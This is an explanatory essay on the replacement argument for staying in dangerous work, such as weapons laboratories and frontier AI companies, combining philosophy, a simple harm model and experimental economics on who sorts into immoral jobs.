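# Selection effects when safety-conscious researchers leave dangerous projects

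## What is the argument that someone worse will take the job?

People who doubt that a project is safe or moral sometimes refuse to work on it or leave after they have started. Either choice can cause a selection effect, which is a change in who does the work and therefore in how much care goes into it. The replacement argument is that a careful person should take or keep such a job because it may otherwise go to someone with fewer scruples. People have made this argument about weapons laboratories and oil companies, and they now make it about frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

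The usual starting point in philosophy is a story that Bernard Williams told in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he is not too keen on them himself, but that George's refusal will not make the laboratory go away. He adds that the job will go instead to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. The older man made the offer partly because that zeal alarms him.

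J. J. C. Smart's half of the book defends utilitarianism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences for everyone's welfare. Williams held that a utilitarian must tell George to accept the job and must consider that answer obvious. Williams thought the answer was wrong because it sets George against convictions he has built his life around.

In Williams's story, George knows that the laboratory will carry on without him and what sort of man would take the job instead. But he learned this from somebody who is trying to recruit him, and the reader can take it as true only because Williams invented the story. George would also help the world by working less energetically than the other man, which is an unusual thing to want from an employee.

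### The four premises

For the replacement argument to work outside the story, four things have to be true:

1. Someone else will fill the post.
2. That successor will be less careful.
3. The holder of the post has enough discretion for care to matter.
4. Staying in the post does not change the person who holds it.

A person's replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do their work if they didn't. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, accounts for it by subtracting what the replacement would have achieved. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same method, the harm George would prevent by taking the job is the harm his rival would do minus the harm George would do himself.

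This calculation assumes that there is one vacancy and that only one person is replaced, and both assumptions are doubtful. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), takes the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as signs that they are short of talent. If so, a new recruit adds to the total amount of work done and does not simply replace an equally good candidate. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that one refusal sets off a chain of replacements, since the person who takes the job may leave another that somebody else then fills. If George's rival would have come from another weapons laboratory, George's accepting the job leaves the rival working there just as zealously, so accepting does less good than it first appeared.

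The evidence on the first premise is whether employers filled past vacancies, how quickly they did so, and what happened to the work in the meantime. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) offers another test, which is for a candidate to ask the employer what it would do without them. The answer needs some discounting, because an employer who wants to hire a worried candidate has a reason to make the alternative sound alarming.

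Candidates rarely know who is next in line, so the premise that someone less careful would take the job is usually a guess about the pool of applicants. 80,000 Hours points out that employers try to pick the best applicant, however imperfectly, so an offer is some evidence that the person who receives it would do the work better than the runner-up. If the work is harmful, the stronger candidate may do more harm by accepting, because a runner-up with fewer scruples may also be less able and the project may move more slowly. Testing the premise would mean comparing the stated views and decisions of people who left with those of their successors, and looking at who accepts work that others think immoral.

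Some posts allow much more discretion than others. MacAskill's example of someone who used it well is Oskar Schindler, who managed munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler was in charge of his factories, whereas a newly qualified chemist with a supervisor and a research plan has much less discretion and may simply be dismissed for working slowly. Weapons research has a further limit. The philosopher John Forge points out in Philosophy Now that the concerns and intentions of the people who invented the atomic bomb have long since faded, but the bomb remains. A designer's care may stop mattering once other people control the design. The relevant evidence is documented cases in which someone in a post changed what a project did, compared with cases in which superiors overruled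 them.

Williams examines the last premise least. He considers how the job would affect George, but mostly as a matter of bad feelings, which he thinks a consistent utilitarian can give little or no weight. He does not dwell on the possibility that George might come to like the work. To test this, researchers could compare the same people's judgement before and after some years in the job, preferably alongside similar people who refused it.

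### Complicity and co-optation

The replacement argument has two main replies, which people often confuse. One is that George would be complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. The other is that the laboratory would co-opt him, so that its aims would gradually replace his own.

The charge of complicity can stand even if all four premises are true. If George takes the job, slows the research for thirty years and never stops disliking it, he has still spent thirty years helping to make chemical weapons. Forge endorses refusing war research under any circumstances. Leveringhaus, reviewing Forge's book *The Morality of Weapons Research*, summarizes its thesis as the claim that inventing or improving weaponry is neither permissible nor excusable. 80,000 Hours takes a milder, more practical view, that there is a strong common-sense case for not doing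 harmful work oneself even if it would get done either way. These objections don't depend on a forecast about the successor, so better forecasts will not answer them.

MacAskill also makes a moral argument. He thinks that when a person in a controversial job does no more harm than their replacement would have done, and some people end up better off, even the supposed victims would ask that person to take the job if they understood the situation. But he declines to defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, partly because he doubts that a morally sensitive person could bring themselves to do such work.

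The claim that people are co-opted contradicts the fourth premise. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this might happen at an AI company. Colleagues influence one another for reasons that have little to do with argument, and most of them already believe in the company's decisions, since otherwise they would not work there. Pay often rewards those who stay longer, and some employees do not leave when they think they should. MacAskill raises a similar worry about lucrative professions, where a young idealist may absorb the outlook of wealthy colleagues. He suggests announcing one's intentions widely beforehand, so that a change of heart would be embarrassing.

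Some insiders report feeling the pressure. Mrinank Sharma led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, until he left in February 2026. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had seen "within myself" how hard it is to let values govern actions. This is the testimony of one person, who noticed the problem and left. Someone the company had thoroughly co-opted would not write such a letter, so farewell posts are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

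The fourth premise can also be partly true. A careful person can drift a fair way toward their employer's views and still be more careful than whoever would have taken the job instead, so the replacement argument still holds, though more weakly. The charge of complicity does not vary by degree in the same way, or at least not with the character of the successor.

### Kinds of exit and kinds of post

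The replacement argument does not apply equally to every way of staying out of a project one objects to. When George refuses to join, the laboratory loses only a candidate and turns to the next one. Someone who leaves takes away experience that a newcomer will need time to acquire, so a departure can set the project back more than a refusal does. It can also remove a critic whom colleagues had learned to listen to.

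When a person leaves quietly, without giving reasons openly, outsiders learn nothing and colleagues may not learn much. The person may still have had objections. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed.

A researcher who leaves publicly and explains why may influence people who had no part in the decision. Williams calls one such influence the precedent effect, in which people take what somebody has actually done as a sign of what one may do. He set it aside in George's case because George is too obscure for anyone to copy. The effect depends on the publicity of the act and the standing of the person, and a senior researcher with a large following has both.

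Some researchers leave to found a rival. In 2021 seven members of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, in connection with differences over safety. Such departures move safety-conscious people from one project to another of the same kind. The new developer may be more careful, but it also adds to the number of developers.

The kind of post matters as much as the manner of leaving. A building post advances the dangerous project. At an AI company, building posts include research on larger or more efficient models, and 80,000 Hours would add most jobs in sales, fundraising and marketing, since these help the company grow. A safety post exists to reduce the harm the project does, for example through research on keeping models under control or protecting them from theft. The boundary is not always clear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of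 its answers, began as a way to make models behave as their users want, but it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful.

If the first premise is false, the effect on the argument depends on the kind of post. If nobody replaces a person who leaves a building post, the project slows down, which is what the objector wanted, and the replacement argument fails. When a safety post goes unfilled, the project continues with fewer checks. That may be worse than having a mediocre successor, which strengthens the case for staying. So a researcher deciding whether to leave needs to ask which kind of post they hold before asking who would fill it.

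The number of people who leave also matters. One refusal will often make little difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on AI capabilities is an increase of one part in 6,000. But each of the 6,000 can reason the same way, and people who consider only their own exit miss two effects of many people refusing or leaving together. An employer may run out of good candidates, which weakens the first premise. But those who remain are then, on average, the people with the fewest doubts, so any selection effect is at its largest.

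So far, people have quit over AI safety both individually and in groups. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable exits or mass statements by staff of frontier AI companies since 2023. One was a statement without an exit, an open letter in July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Economists use the term "voice" for trying to change things by objecting from inside, and according to the replacement argument, this is what people who stay should do.

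### The argument in use

In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly explained why AI companies continue with work that many of their own staff think could cause human extinction. He was writing in a personal capacity, in reply to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning. Marks cited commercial incentives and a belief that the companies are in a race with "less responsible" developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely.

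The second reason is the replacement argument applied to a company instead of to George. Marks was explaining the belief and did not say whether he shared it. Coxon had described it too, as a critic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are locked in a race, on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this belief influences a company, because commercial motives would lead it to act the same way. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports a more cynical reading from critics, who say that the companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them.

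When a company stops building, its rivals are already at work, so there is no vacancy to fill. The effect depends on how much of its customers, researchers and investment would pass to them, and whether they would then go faster or feel able to slow down. The existence of a less careful developer is also not enough to justify continuing, since every company except the least careful one can truthfully point to one. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company might reduce the overall risk by moving faster, but only if such a company exists. Coxon thought neither of his former employers was acting responsibly.

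Marks gave a separate reason for his own job: he hopes that his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely. That reason can hold even if his successor would be no worse, as long as the research does some good that would not have happened without him. Coxon had spent three years building models, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. A researcher who stays in such a job and shares Coxon's fears cannot give Marks's reason, and has to rely on the replacement argument or on a belief that the models will do more good than harm.

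## When does one person's departure make the work more dangerous?

A departure makes a project more dangerous only under certain conditions, which a small model can show. The model combines the four premises of the replacement argument into a single comparison. Its numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate how the answer changes when an assumption changes.

### Leaving a building post

Suppose an engineer has a building job on a weapons project. If the person in that job took no care, the work would do harm h over the years she expects to stay. Her care, c, is the share of that harm she prevents, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If she stays, she does harm h(1 − c).

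If she leaves, the employer refills the post with probability r, and the successor has care c'. The expected harm after she has gone is r × h(1 − c'). Leaving makes matters worse only if

r × h(1 − c') > h(1 − c).

Let h be 100, her care 0.6 and the successor's care 0.3. If she stays, she does 40 units of harm. A successor would do 70, so if the chance of a successor is r, the expected harm from leaving is 70r. The two are equal when r is 40/70, or about 0.57. She does less harm by staying if r is higher than that, but if r is lower she does less harm by leaving, even though any successor would do much more harm than she would.

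The harm h appears on both sides and cancels, so the break-even value of r is (1 − c)/(1 − c'). A more dangerous project makes her decision matter more but does not by itself strengthen the case for staying. If the successor would be at least as careful as she is, the ratio is 1 or more, so her leaving cannot increase the harm.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm if she stays | Harm if she leaves | Break-even r |
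|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 70r | 0.57 |
| Her care is 0.9 | 10 | 70r | 0.14 |
| The successor's care is 0.5 | 40 | 50r | 0.80 |
| The successor gets through 80% as much work | 40 | 56r | 0.71 |
| The job wears her care down to an average of 0.4 | 60 | 70r | 0.86 |
| Care can affect only a fifth of the harm | 88 | 94r | 0.94 |

An exceptionally careful engineer has a strong case for staying, since a one-in-seven chance of a careless successor is enough to justify it. Most of the other changes weaken that case. The last row, where superiors set the design and the schedule, matters most for junior staff. There, a careful engineer does nearly as much damage as a careless one, so she would have to be 94% sure of being replaced before staying was the better choice. George, the newly qualified chemist in Williams's story, is probably closer to that row than to the first.

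The probability r can also be read as the share of the remaining time in which someone is doing the engineer's work. If that work has two years left to run and her employer takes more than about ten months to replace her, the vacancy prevents more harm than her successor's carelessness adds. This assumes that her colleagues don't pick up her work in the meantime. If they do, r is higher than the length of the vacancy suggests.

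### How likely is the employer to find someone?

The philosophical case for taking controversial jobs has mostly assumed that r is close to 1. MacAskill imagines Sophie, an altruistic graduate who takes a well-paid job as a petrochemical engineer so that she can give away much of her salary. He argues that more people want such jobs than there are jobs, so somebody else would do the work if she refused. Her taking the job is therefore unlikely to increase carbon dioxide emissions, and she might find ways to reduce them slightly. In the model, when r is 1, leaving makes things worse whenever c is greater than c', so being even slightly more careful than the replacement is enough to justify staying.

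But MacAskill also writes, on the page before, that controversial careers can pay more because fewer people want them. Both statements can be true, since high pay may attract enough applicants to fill the posts. In that case, though, each refusal makes the project slightly more expensive, and if pay rises enough, an employer will hire fewer people.

Economists would describe this with two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, s, measures how strongly the number of people willing to do a job responds to pay, and the elasticity of demand, d, measures how strongly the number employers want to hire responds. When one worker leaves a competitive labour market, pay rises a little, which draws in some new people and leads employers to make do with slightly fewer staff. The share of the lost worker that the market replaces, r, is s/(s + d). If the two elasticities are equal, r is 0.5 and the engineer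 in the first row of the table should leave. For r to reach 0.57, supply has to be a third more responsive than demand. A government that will pay any price for a bomb has a d near zero, which pushes r towards 1. If only a few dozen people in the world can do the job, s is near zero and so is r.

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its founding ideas but later came to think it had oversold the simple version. In a 2015 article, it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a job's direct impact is typically close to zero, and for having used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful work. The article's main point is that replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, so the remaining harm can still be large. Suppose a candidate with care of 0.3 is considering a building post, and there is an even chance that somebody equally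 careless will take it if he refuses. Accepting does 70 units of harm and refusing leads to an expected 35, so accepting adds 35.

The model has so far ignored where the successor comes from, which leaves out the chain of replacements that Todd calls the "Iteration Effect". Suppose the engineer's successor already does 70 units of harm in a similar post at a second weapons laboratory. Before she leaves, the two of them together do 110. If he moves into her post and nobody takes his, the total drops to 70. If somebody equally careless leaves harmless work to take his old post, the total rises to 140. The break-even chance of that second hire is 0.57 again, because the vacancy has only moved to another laboratory. So r is best understood as the chance that the chain ends with somebody new entering weapons work, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody fills her post.

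MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in his example, but sets this aside because it doesn't affect his basic philosophical point. It does affect whether a particular engineer can rely on that point. Leaving also only moves the harm if she goes on to do the same kind of work at a rival, whereas if she takes a job that reduces the danger, the benefits of that job count in favour of leaving.

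### Leaving a safety post

The calculation is different for a safety post, because leaving it vacant doesn't reduce harm. Suppose a researcher's work removes harm b from a project, a successor would remove b', and the employer replaces her with probability r. When she leaves, the expected loss in harm reduction is b − r × b'. If she removes 30 units of harm and the successor would remove 20, the loss is 10 when the employer is certain to replace her and 30 when it is certain not to. At the refill rate of 0.57, the loss is about 19.

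Whatever the refill rate, her departure can help only if her successor would be better than she is. Even an equally good successor would leave a loss of about 13 units at the same refill rate, so she doesn't need to predict that somebody reckless will take over. The case for staying is therefore much stronger than in a building post, and it requires a weaker assumption.

The career-choice literature has studied the same problem more closely in charity work. MacAskill guesses that about half of the benefit a typical graduate produces in a charity job would have happened anyway. If that guess held for safety research, the researcher above would take away 15 of her 30 units by leaving. 80,000 Hours also worried that its early writing had discouraged some people from taking useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours, by leading them to think somebody else would do just as well.

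A departure can make the work safer when the safety post mainly makes the project look respectable or gets its products out sooner. Suppose a researcher whose reputation makes her hard to replace removes 30 units of harm through her work. Her name on the company's safety reports also reassures customers and regulators enough to bring forward a risky release, which adds 45 units, so her post does 15 units of harm on balance. A less eminent successor might remove 20 and add 25, because their name would reassure fewer people. Her leaving therefore cuts the harm from 15 to 5 if the employer replaces her, and to zero if it does not.

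It is hard for a researcher to tell which kind of safety post she holds. One useful clue is whether her work has ever delayed or changed a release against the wishes of the people who wanted to ship it. If it never has, b may be small even if the research is good. She might also ask what the company would lose if she left, and find that the loss would mostly be to its public relations.

### When several careful people leave

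In the engineer's calculation, her colleagues were fixed. Suppose instead that a team has five people in building posts, with care levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.66. The most careful member leaves and the employer hires somebody at 0.4, lowering the average to 0.56. Then the next most careful leaves and the employer again hires somebody at 0.4, lowering the average to 0.48. If each post would do 100 units of harm without any care, the team's total harm rises from 170 to 220 and then to 260.

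If the employer cannot replace either of them, the average still falls, to 0.60 and then 0.53. But total harm also falls, from 170 to 160 and then 140, because fewer people are doing the work. So a team can become less careful on average while the project becomes less dangerous. People who warn that departures leave only the reckless behind are usually talking about the average.

Some decisions depend on a minimum number of objectors. Suppose the team can stop a launch only if three people with care of 0.7 or more object. The original team has exactly three, so after the first departure it can no longer stop a launch unless the new recruit is unusually careful. If there is a one-in-five chance of a launch that would do 200 units of harm and that the three would have stopped, the first departure adds 40 units of expected harm. That is far more than the 10 units avoided if the post stays empty.

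The second careful person to leave does no further damage of this kind, and can truthfully say that staying would not have stopped the launch. In this way, one resignation can lead to several. In a team with four such people, any one of them can leave without weakening the veto, but two may leave at the same time because each has correctly worked out that one departure would be harmless. Few organisations count objections so formally, but a manager who would overrule two senior colleagues may hesitate to overrule three.

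### Why the most careful might leave first

The most careful people leave first in this example, which follows an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers and members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or press for improvement, which he called voice. He argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go, and that they would also have complained most effectively.

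One of his examples is schooling. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, so the school loses the families who would have fought hardest to improve it. Another is the Nigerian railways, which lost their best critics when their most demanding customers switched to road haulage. Because public money covered the losses, the managers were under less pressure to respond than a private firm would have been. A weapons laboratory with a guaranteed budget is in a similar position.

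Hirschman also considered organisations whose output affects people even after they leave. A parent can take a child out of a bad school but still lives in a society the school helped to shape. Likewise, an engineer who resigns from a bomb project still lives in a world with the bomb. For people in this position, Hirschman thought, the real choice is between objecting from inside and objecting from outside.

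Critics of the theory pointed out that exit and voice are separate decisions, so a person can also object while leaving, or stay and say nothing. Staying silent is a problem for the replacement argument, because an insider who never objects may still do her own work carefully but doesn't add to the number of people who could stop a launch.

The threat to leave can also make an insider's objections more effective, since an employer has a reason to listen to somebody it needs. This depends on r being low. If the employer could replace her within a week, the first premise of the replacement argument is secure, but her objections carry little weight and she probably has little discretion. If she is hard to replace, she has influence inside, but her resignation would also slow the project. The first and third premises therefore tend to conflict, and both may be clearly true for fewer people than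 the argument's popularity would suggest.

In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo reported considerable support for one of Hirschman's conjectures in a large set of data on complaints about local telephone service, although their theoretical model gave no clear prediction about how complaints vary with the structure of the industry. Telephone customers lose little by switching, but an employee gives up a salary, colleagues and often a sense of purpose, so the most careful person on a team may not be the first to leave.

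*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies a similar idea to groups of believers. The name comes from a physics technique for cooling a cloud of trapped atoms. Only unusually fast atoms can escape the trap, and each takes more than its share of the energy, so the atoms left behind are colder on average. When a group of believers suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy, the first to leave is likely to be a relative sceptic who had been restraining the others. The remaining members then argue among themselves, and the middle of the group is closer to its fanatical end.

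*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes two effects, and the evidence for each is different. The first is the arithmetic of the five-person team, in which the average shifts although nobody has changed their mind. The second is that the remaining members become more extreme because they now hear only one side. The essay gives the example of the novelist Ayn Rand's followers, who split after her affair with Nathaniel Branden came to light. Those who stayed with her were the firmest believers, perhaps joined by some undecided members who no longer heard the moderates. The essay also suggests that an outspoken dissenter protects milder ones, whose disagreement looks reasonable by comparison. If that is right, the departure of the person at 0.9 might silence the person at 0.7 as well. A reader replied that a lone contrarian can instead discourage dissent by showing everybody else what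 dissenters look like.

Yudkowsky's account of what happens after a shock drew on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study of a small group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. The book reported that when the saucers did not come, the group held on to its belief and began recruiting. According to *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025), the leader, Dorothy Martin, instead recanted, her group dissolved and its efforts to win converts ceased. A 2011 Slate article, which a reader quoted beneath Yudkowsky's essay, had already reported that later studies of failed prophecies found no surge of recruitment and that most groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. These findings don't affect the arithmetic, but the claim that a shrinking group becomes more extreme has lost its best-known example.

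A research team also differs from a sect because an employer chooses its new members. If managers replace the person at 0.9 with someone at 0.8, they nearly undo the effect of the departure. And if the replacement argument is persuasive, it should be most persuasive to conscientious people, who may then stay while their less committed colleagues leave for better jobs. If the team member at 0.5 is replaced by a recruit at 0.4, the average falls only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the team can still stop a launch.

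### The missing numbers

MacAskill's 50% is a guess, and 80,000 Hours calls the typical importance of replaceability "highly uncertain". It thinks anyone who wants to be confident that a job makes little difference needs a detailed analysis like the one it once did for doctors. Neither gives a measured rate at which vacated jobs are refilled in weapons research or AI development.

Refill rates should be the easiest of the missing quantities to measure. Employers know how long their posts stay empty, and outsiders could work out much of this from job advertisements and staff lists. It would be harder to trace each successor to a previous job and find out who took that one, but without this an investigator would learn only whether the post was filled. The elasticities for a few hundred specialists in weapons design or model training would be harder still to estimate, because the market is small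 and much of the pay is secret.

There is no agreed way to measure how careful a researcher is. An investigator could count the objections each person recorded, the tests they insisted on or the delays they obtained, but these also depend on how much discretion their job gives them. To find out whether the most careful people leave first, an investigator would have to survey a team's views before anyone resigned, and few employers on dangerous projects would welcome that. The number of objectors it takes to stop a launch is seldom written down, and even the managers may not know it until a launch is stopped.

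The replacement argument depends most on the successor's care, c', which is also the quantity that a person deciding whether to leave is least able to observe. For a few vacated safety posts at OpenAI and other AI companies, outsiders can compare the successor with the person who left. For building posts, the nearest thing to a measurement comes from experiments on who accepts work that other people consider immoral.

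## Do less scrupulous people end up in work thought immoral?

Economists call it sorting when people with different preferences end up in different jobs. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) used Swiss wage records, two laboratory labour markets and a survey of students to investigate whether less scrupulous people sort into work that most people consider immoral, and whether employers have to pay extra for it. The Review of Economics and Statistics has since published a version of the paper.

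The idea is at least as old as Adam Smith, who thought that opera singers and dancers earned so much because the public held their work in low regard. In Schneider and colleagues' model, a worker accepts a job if

w − e − θ × I ≥ u.

A worker accepts a job if w − e − θI is at least u, where w is the wage, e is the cost of the effort, u is what she could get elsewhere, I is how immoral people think the job is, and θ is how much she minds doing immoral work. Suppose a job pays 10, the effort costs 2, she could get 5 elsewhere and her θ is 2. If I is 1, she accepts because the job leaves her with 6. If I is 2, it would leave her with 4, so she refuses unless the employer pays at least 11.

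Employers must therefore pay a premium for work people think immoral, and the workers who accept it are those who mind it least. But the premium can be very small if there are enough people who hardly mind the work to fill every post. A weapons laboratory may therefore have an unusually unscrupulous staff even if it pays no more than other laboratories.

### Pay in industries with a bad name

The researchers asked 177 students in Zurich to rate 20 industries on a scale from −1 (very moral) to +1 (very immoral). Weapons manufacture was rated the most immoral, at 0.71. They compared the ratings with 32,638 wage reports from the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016, adjusting for age, education, experience, region and other factors. Hourly wages were about 14.8% higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral.

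Because Schneider and colleagues had picked these industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with 50 others. Research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study chose the five they thought most immoral and the five they thought most moral, and the researchers drew the remaining 40 at random. The premium was 7.4% when 45 students rated the industries and 9.1% when 303 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland rated them.

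Weapons and ammunition workers earned about 41% more than workers in other industries before adjustment and about 16% more after it. Much of the raw gap therefore reflected who the workers were and where they worked, and some of the remaining 16% may reflect skills or hazards that the survey does not record. Wage records also don't measure workers' scruples, so the researchers had to create their own labour market to study them.

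### Paying students to give bad advice

In 2017 Schneider and colleagues recruited 240 students from two universities in Zurich. Each student first played a game that tested their willingness to lie. The student privately saw a die roll and reported a number to another player, earning 5 Swiss francs plus one more for each point reported (a franc was worth about a dollar). A false report, if trusted, left the other player with nothing and cost UNICEF enough money to treat one child for malaria. The researchers classed the 66 students who lied for gain as having low moral concern (called "less scrupulous" here) and the other 174 as having high moral concern ("scrupulous").

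The students then competed for work in markets of six over 15 rounds, each naming the lowest wage they would accept. The job was to advise a client who had to choose one of ten options. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for a child's treatment, while the tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. In 28 of the markets, workers had to recommend the harmful option in writing and state that it would save the most children. In the other 12, they had to recommend one of the good options. After each round, everyone in the market saw photographs of the workers and who had got the work.

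Almost everyone applied for the honest job. The scrupulous students applied for the dishonest job 61.6% of the time, and the less scrupulous 90.6%. The dishonest job paid on average 2.58 francs a round more than the honest one, whose wage fell towards 2.90 francs. The gap did not close, although the students who refused could see others earn the higher wage each round.

Sorting was far from complete, though. The scrupulous students did dishonest work in about half of the rounds and the less scrupulous in about three-quarters. If the markets for dishonest work had the same mix of students as the whole sample, the less scrupulous were 27.5% of the candidates and about 37% of the people hired, so nearly two-thirds of the dishonest advice came from students who had behaved well in the game.

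Refusals also reduced the amount of harmful work. The honest markets settled at six pieces of advice a round, while the dishonest ones averaged fewer than four. A student who stayed out might therefore have been trying to protect UNICEF's donations or might not have wanted to write the lie, and the experiment could not separate these motives. The experiment's entry in a public trial registry, *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Brun, Schneider and Weber, 2020), dates from three years after the experiment ended, so outsiders cannot confirm that the hypotheses came before the results.

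### A job that somebody will do anyway

The researchers ran a second experiment in 2023, with 354 students, and this time registered their hypotheses in advance. It is the most relevant here because they designed the market so that refusing could not reduce the amount of harmful work. Each market had four jobs to fill in each of 12 rounds, and computer workers took the jobs if the students asked for more than 15 francs.

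In 24 markets, a hired student had to choose the false statement that gun violence is a rare cause of death among American children, which the researchers would show to Americans in a later survey. The student also had to move a donation from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns against gun violence, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun regulation. Only 11.6% of participants thought this work ethical. The student could either move 60 centimes or pay 20 centimes to move only 40. Each centime moved changed the gap between the two organisations' donations by two centimes, so paying reduced the total change from 1.20 francs to 0.80. The computer workers always moved the larger sum, and the students knew this.

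In 23 other markets, students did the reverse. They chose the true statement and moved money from the NRA to Everytown, and could pay 20 centimes to move more. In another 12 markets, the work had no moral significance. Students who did not get one of these jobs earned small fixed sums for moving Lego bricks.

The markets for immoral work were thus designed to fit the replacement argument. Somebody was certain to do the job, whoever did it could reduce a third of the harm, and the worker of last resort was careless. A student who cared only about outcomes therefore had a reason to apply. Suppose she would give α francs of her own to stop the gap between the two donations from moving one franc in the NRA's favour. Taking the job and paying the 20 centimes is then worth α × 0.40 − 0.20 to her, on top of the wage. This is positive if α is more than 0.5, and it rises with α, so the students who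 cared most about the outcome should have asked for the lowest wages.

The scrupulous students applied for the immoral job 79.4% of the time and asked for 1.98 francs on average when they did, compared with 96.8% and 1.13 francs for the less scrupulous. They were 21.5 percentage points less likely to do the immoral job in any given round. In the last five rounds that job paid 0.95 francs, 1.59 times the wage for its moral counterpart. One student left a session over moral objections, giving up substantial earnings while knowing that this would not change the final donations.

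The two groups of students behaved much alike in the moral and neutral markets, so the scrupulous ones didn't compete especially hard to do good. Schneider and colleagues conclude that scrupulous people stay out of immoral work mainly because they are reluctant to do it themselves. To follow the replacement argument, they would have to ignore this reluctance, even if it comes from not wanting to be complicit.

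### How careful were the people who took the job?

The researchers had expected less care in the immoral job, because the less scrupulous students would be doing more of it. Instead, students in the immoral job paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while students in the moral job paid to increase the benefit only about 17% of the time. This is evidence against the replacement argument's premise that people willing to do bad work will do it carelessly.

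Schneider and colleagues offer three tentative explanations, which they thought of after seeing the results. The first is that the immoral job paid more, so the students who had it could better afford 20 centimes. When the researchers adjusted for the wage, the gap shrank from 17 points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant. The second is moral cleansing, in which people who feel bad about accepting a job make up for it with a good deed. The third is moral licensing, in which people who already have a worthy job feel entitled to be selfish in it. The experiment was not designed to test cleansing or licensing.

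The replacement argument compares two people in the same job, but this result compares people in two different kinds of job, so it does not settle whether a successor would be less careful. When the researchers pooled the moral and immoral markets, scrupulous students took the costly option in 40% of their jobs and other students did so in 16%, so scruples did predict care.

They did not reduce the harm much, though. At those rates, a scrupulous student in the immoral job would prevent about 13% of the harm and a less scrupulous one about 5%. With these figures, the harm model in the previous section gives a break-even refill rate of about 0.92. Outside a laboratory, where an employer sometimes fails to find anybody, a scrupulous person with so little discretion would usually do better to refuse. Also, another student, not a computer worker, normally replaced a student who refused, because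 the students almost always asked for far less than 15 francs. The replacement might also pay to reduce the harm.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The scrupulous students often turned down work that they knew would go ahead without them. In other experiments, similar knowledge has made people more willing to cause harm. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money to let a mouse die. They made some participants less likely than others to be pivotal, meaning that their own choice would decide the outcome.

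Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) recruited 252 people, mostly undergraduates, for the experiment in their manuscript *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take 10 euros and have one healthy young mouse gassed, or to take nothing and let it live. They had already watched a video of mice dying in this way. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who chose the killing received 10 euros, and all eight mice died if even one person chose it.

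A member of such a group can save the mice only if all seven of the others refuse the money. If each of them has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven do is about 48%. If each has a 50% chance, it is below 1%. A significantly larger share of people chose the killing in groups than alone, even though a pivotal person in a group would be killing eight mice instead of one. Those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to choose it. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have been gassed anyway, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

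All the mice in the group condition died, so the people who had doubted that refusing would save any were right. But they were right partly because people who expected somebody else to take the money took it themselves. In a labour market, a high refill rate may likewise depend partly on how many candidates believe that it is high.

The same pattern appeared when people chose between keeping 10 euros and giving 15 to a charity for children with cancer. When they made that choice a second time, those in groups were more selfish on average than before, while those deciding alone were not. In a version where group members decided one after another, almost nobody gave to the charity after learning that an earlier member had taken the money. If this carries over to dangerous projects, a few widely known cases of people accepting jobs might weaken others' objections more than a general belief that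 the jobs are easy to fill.

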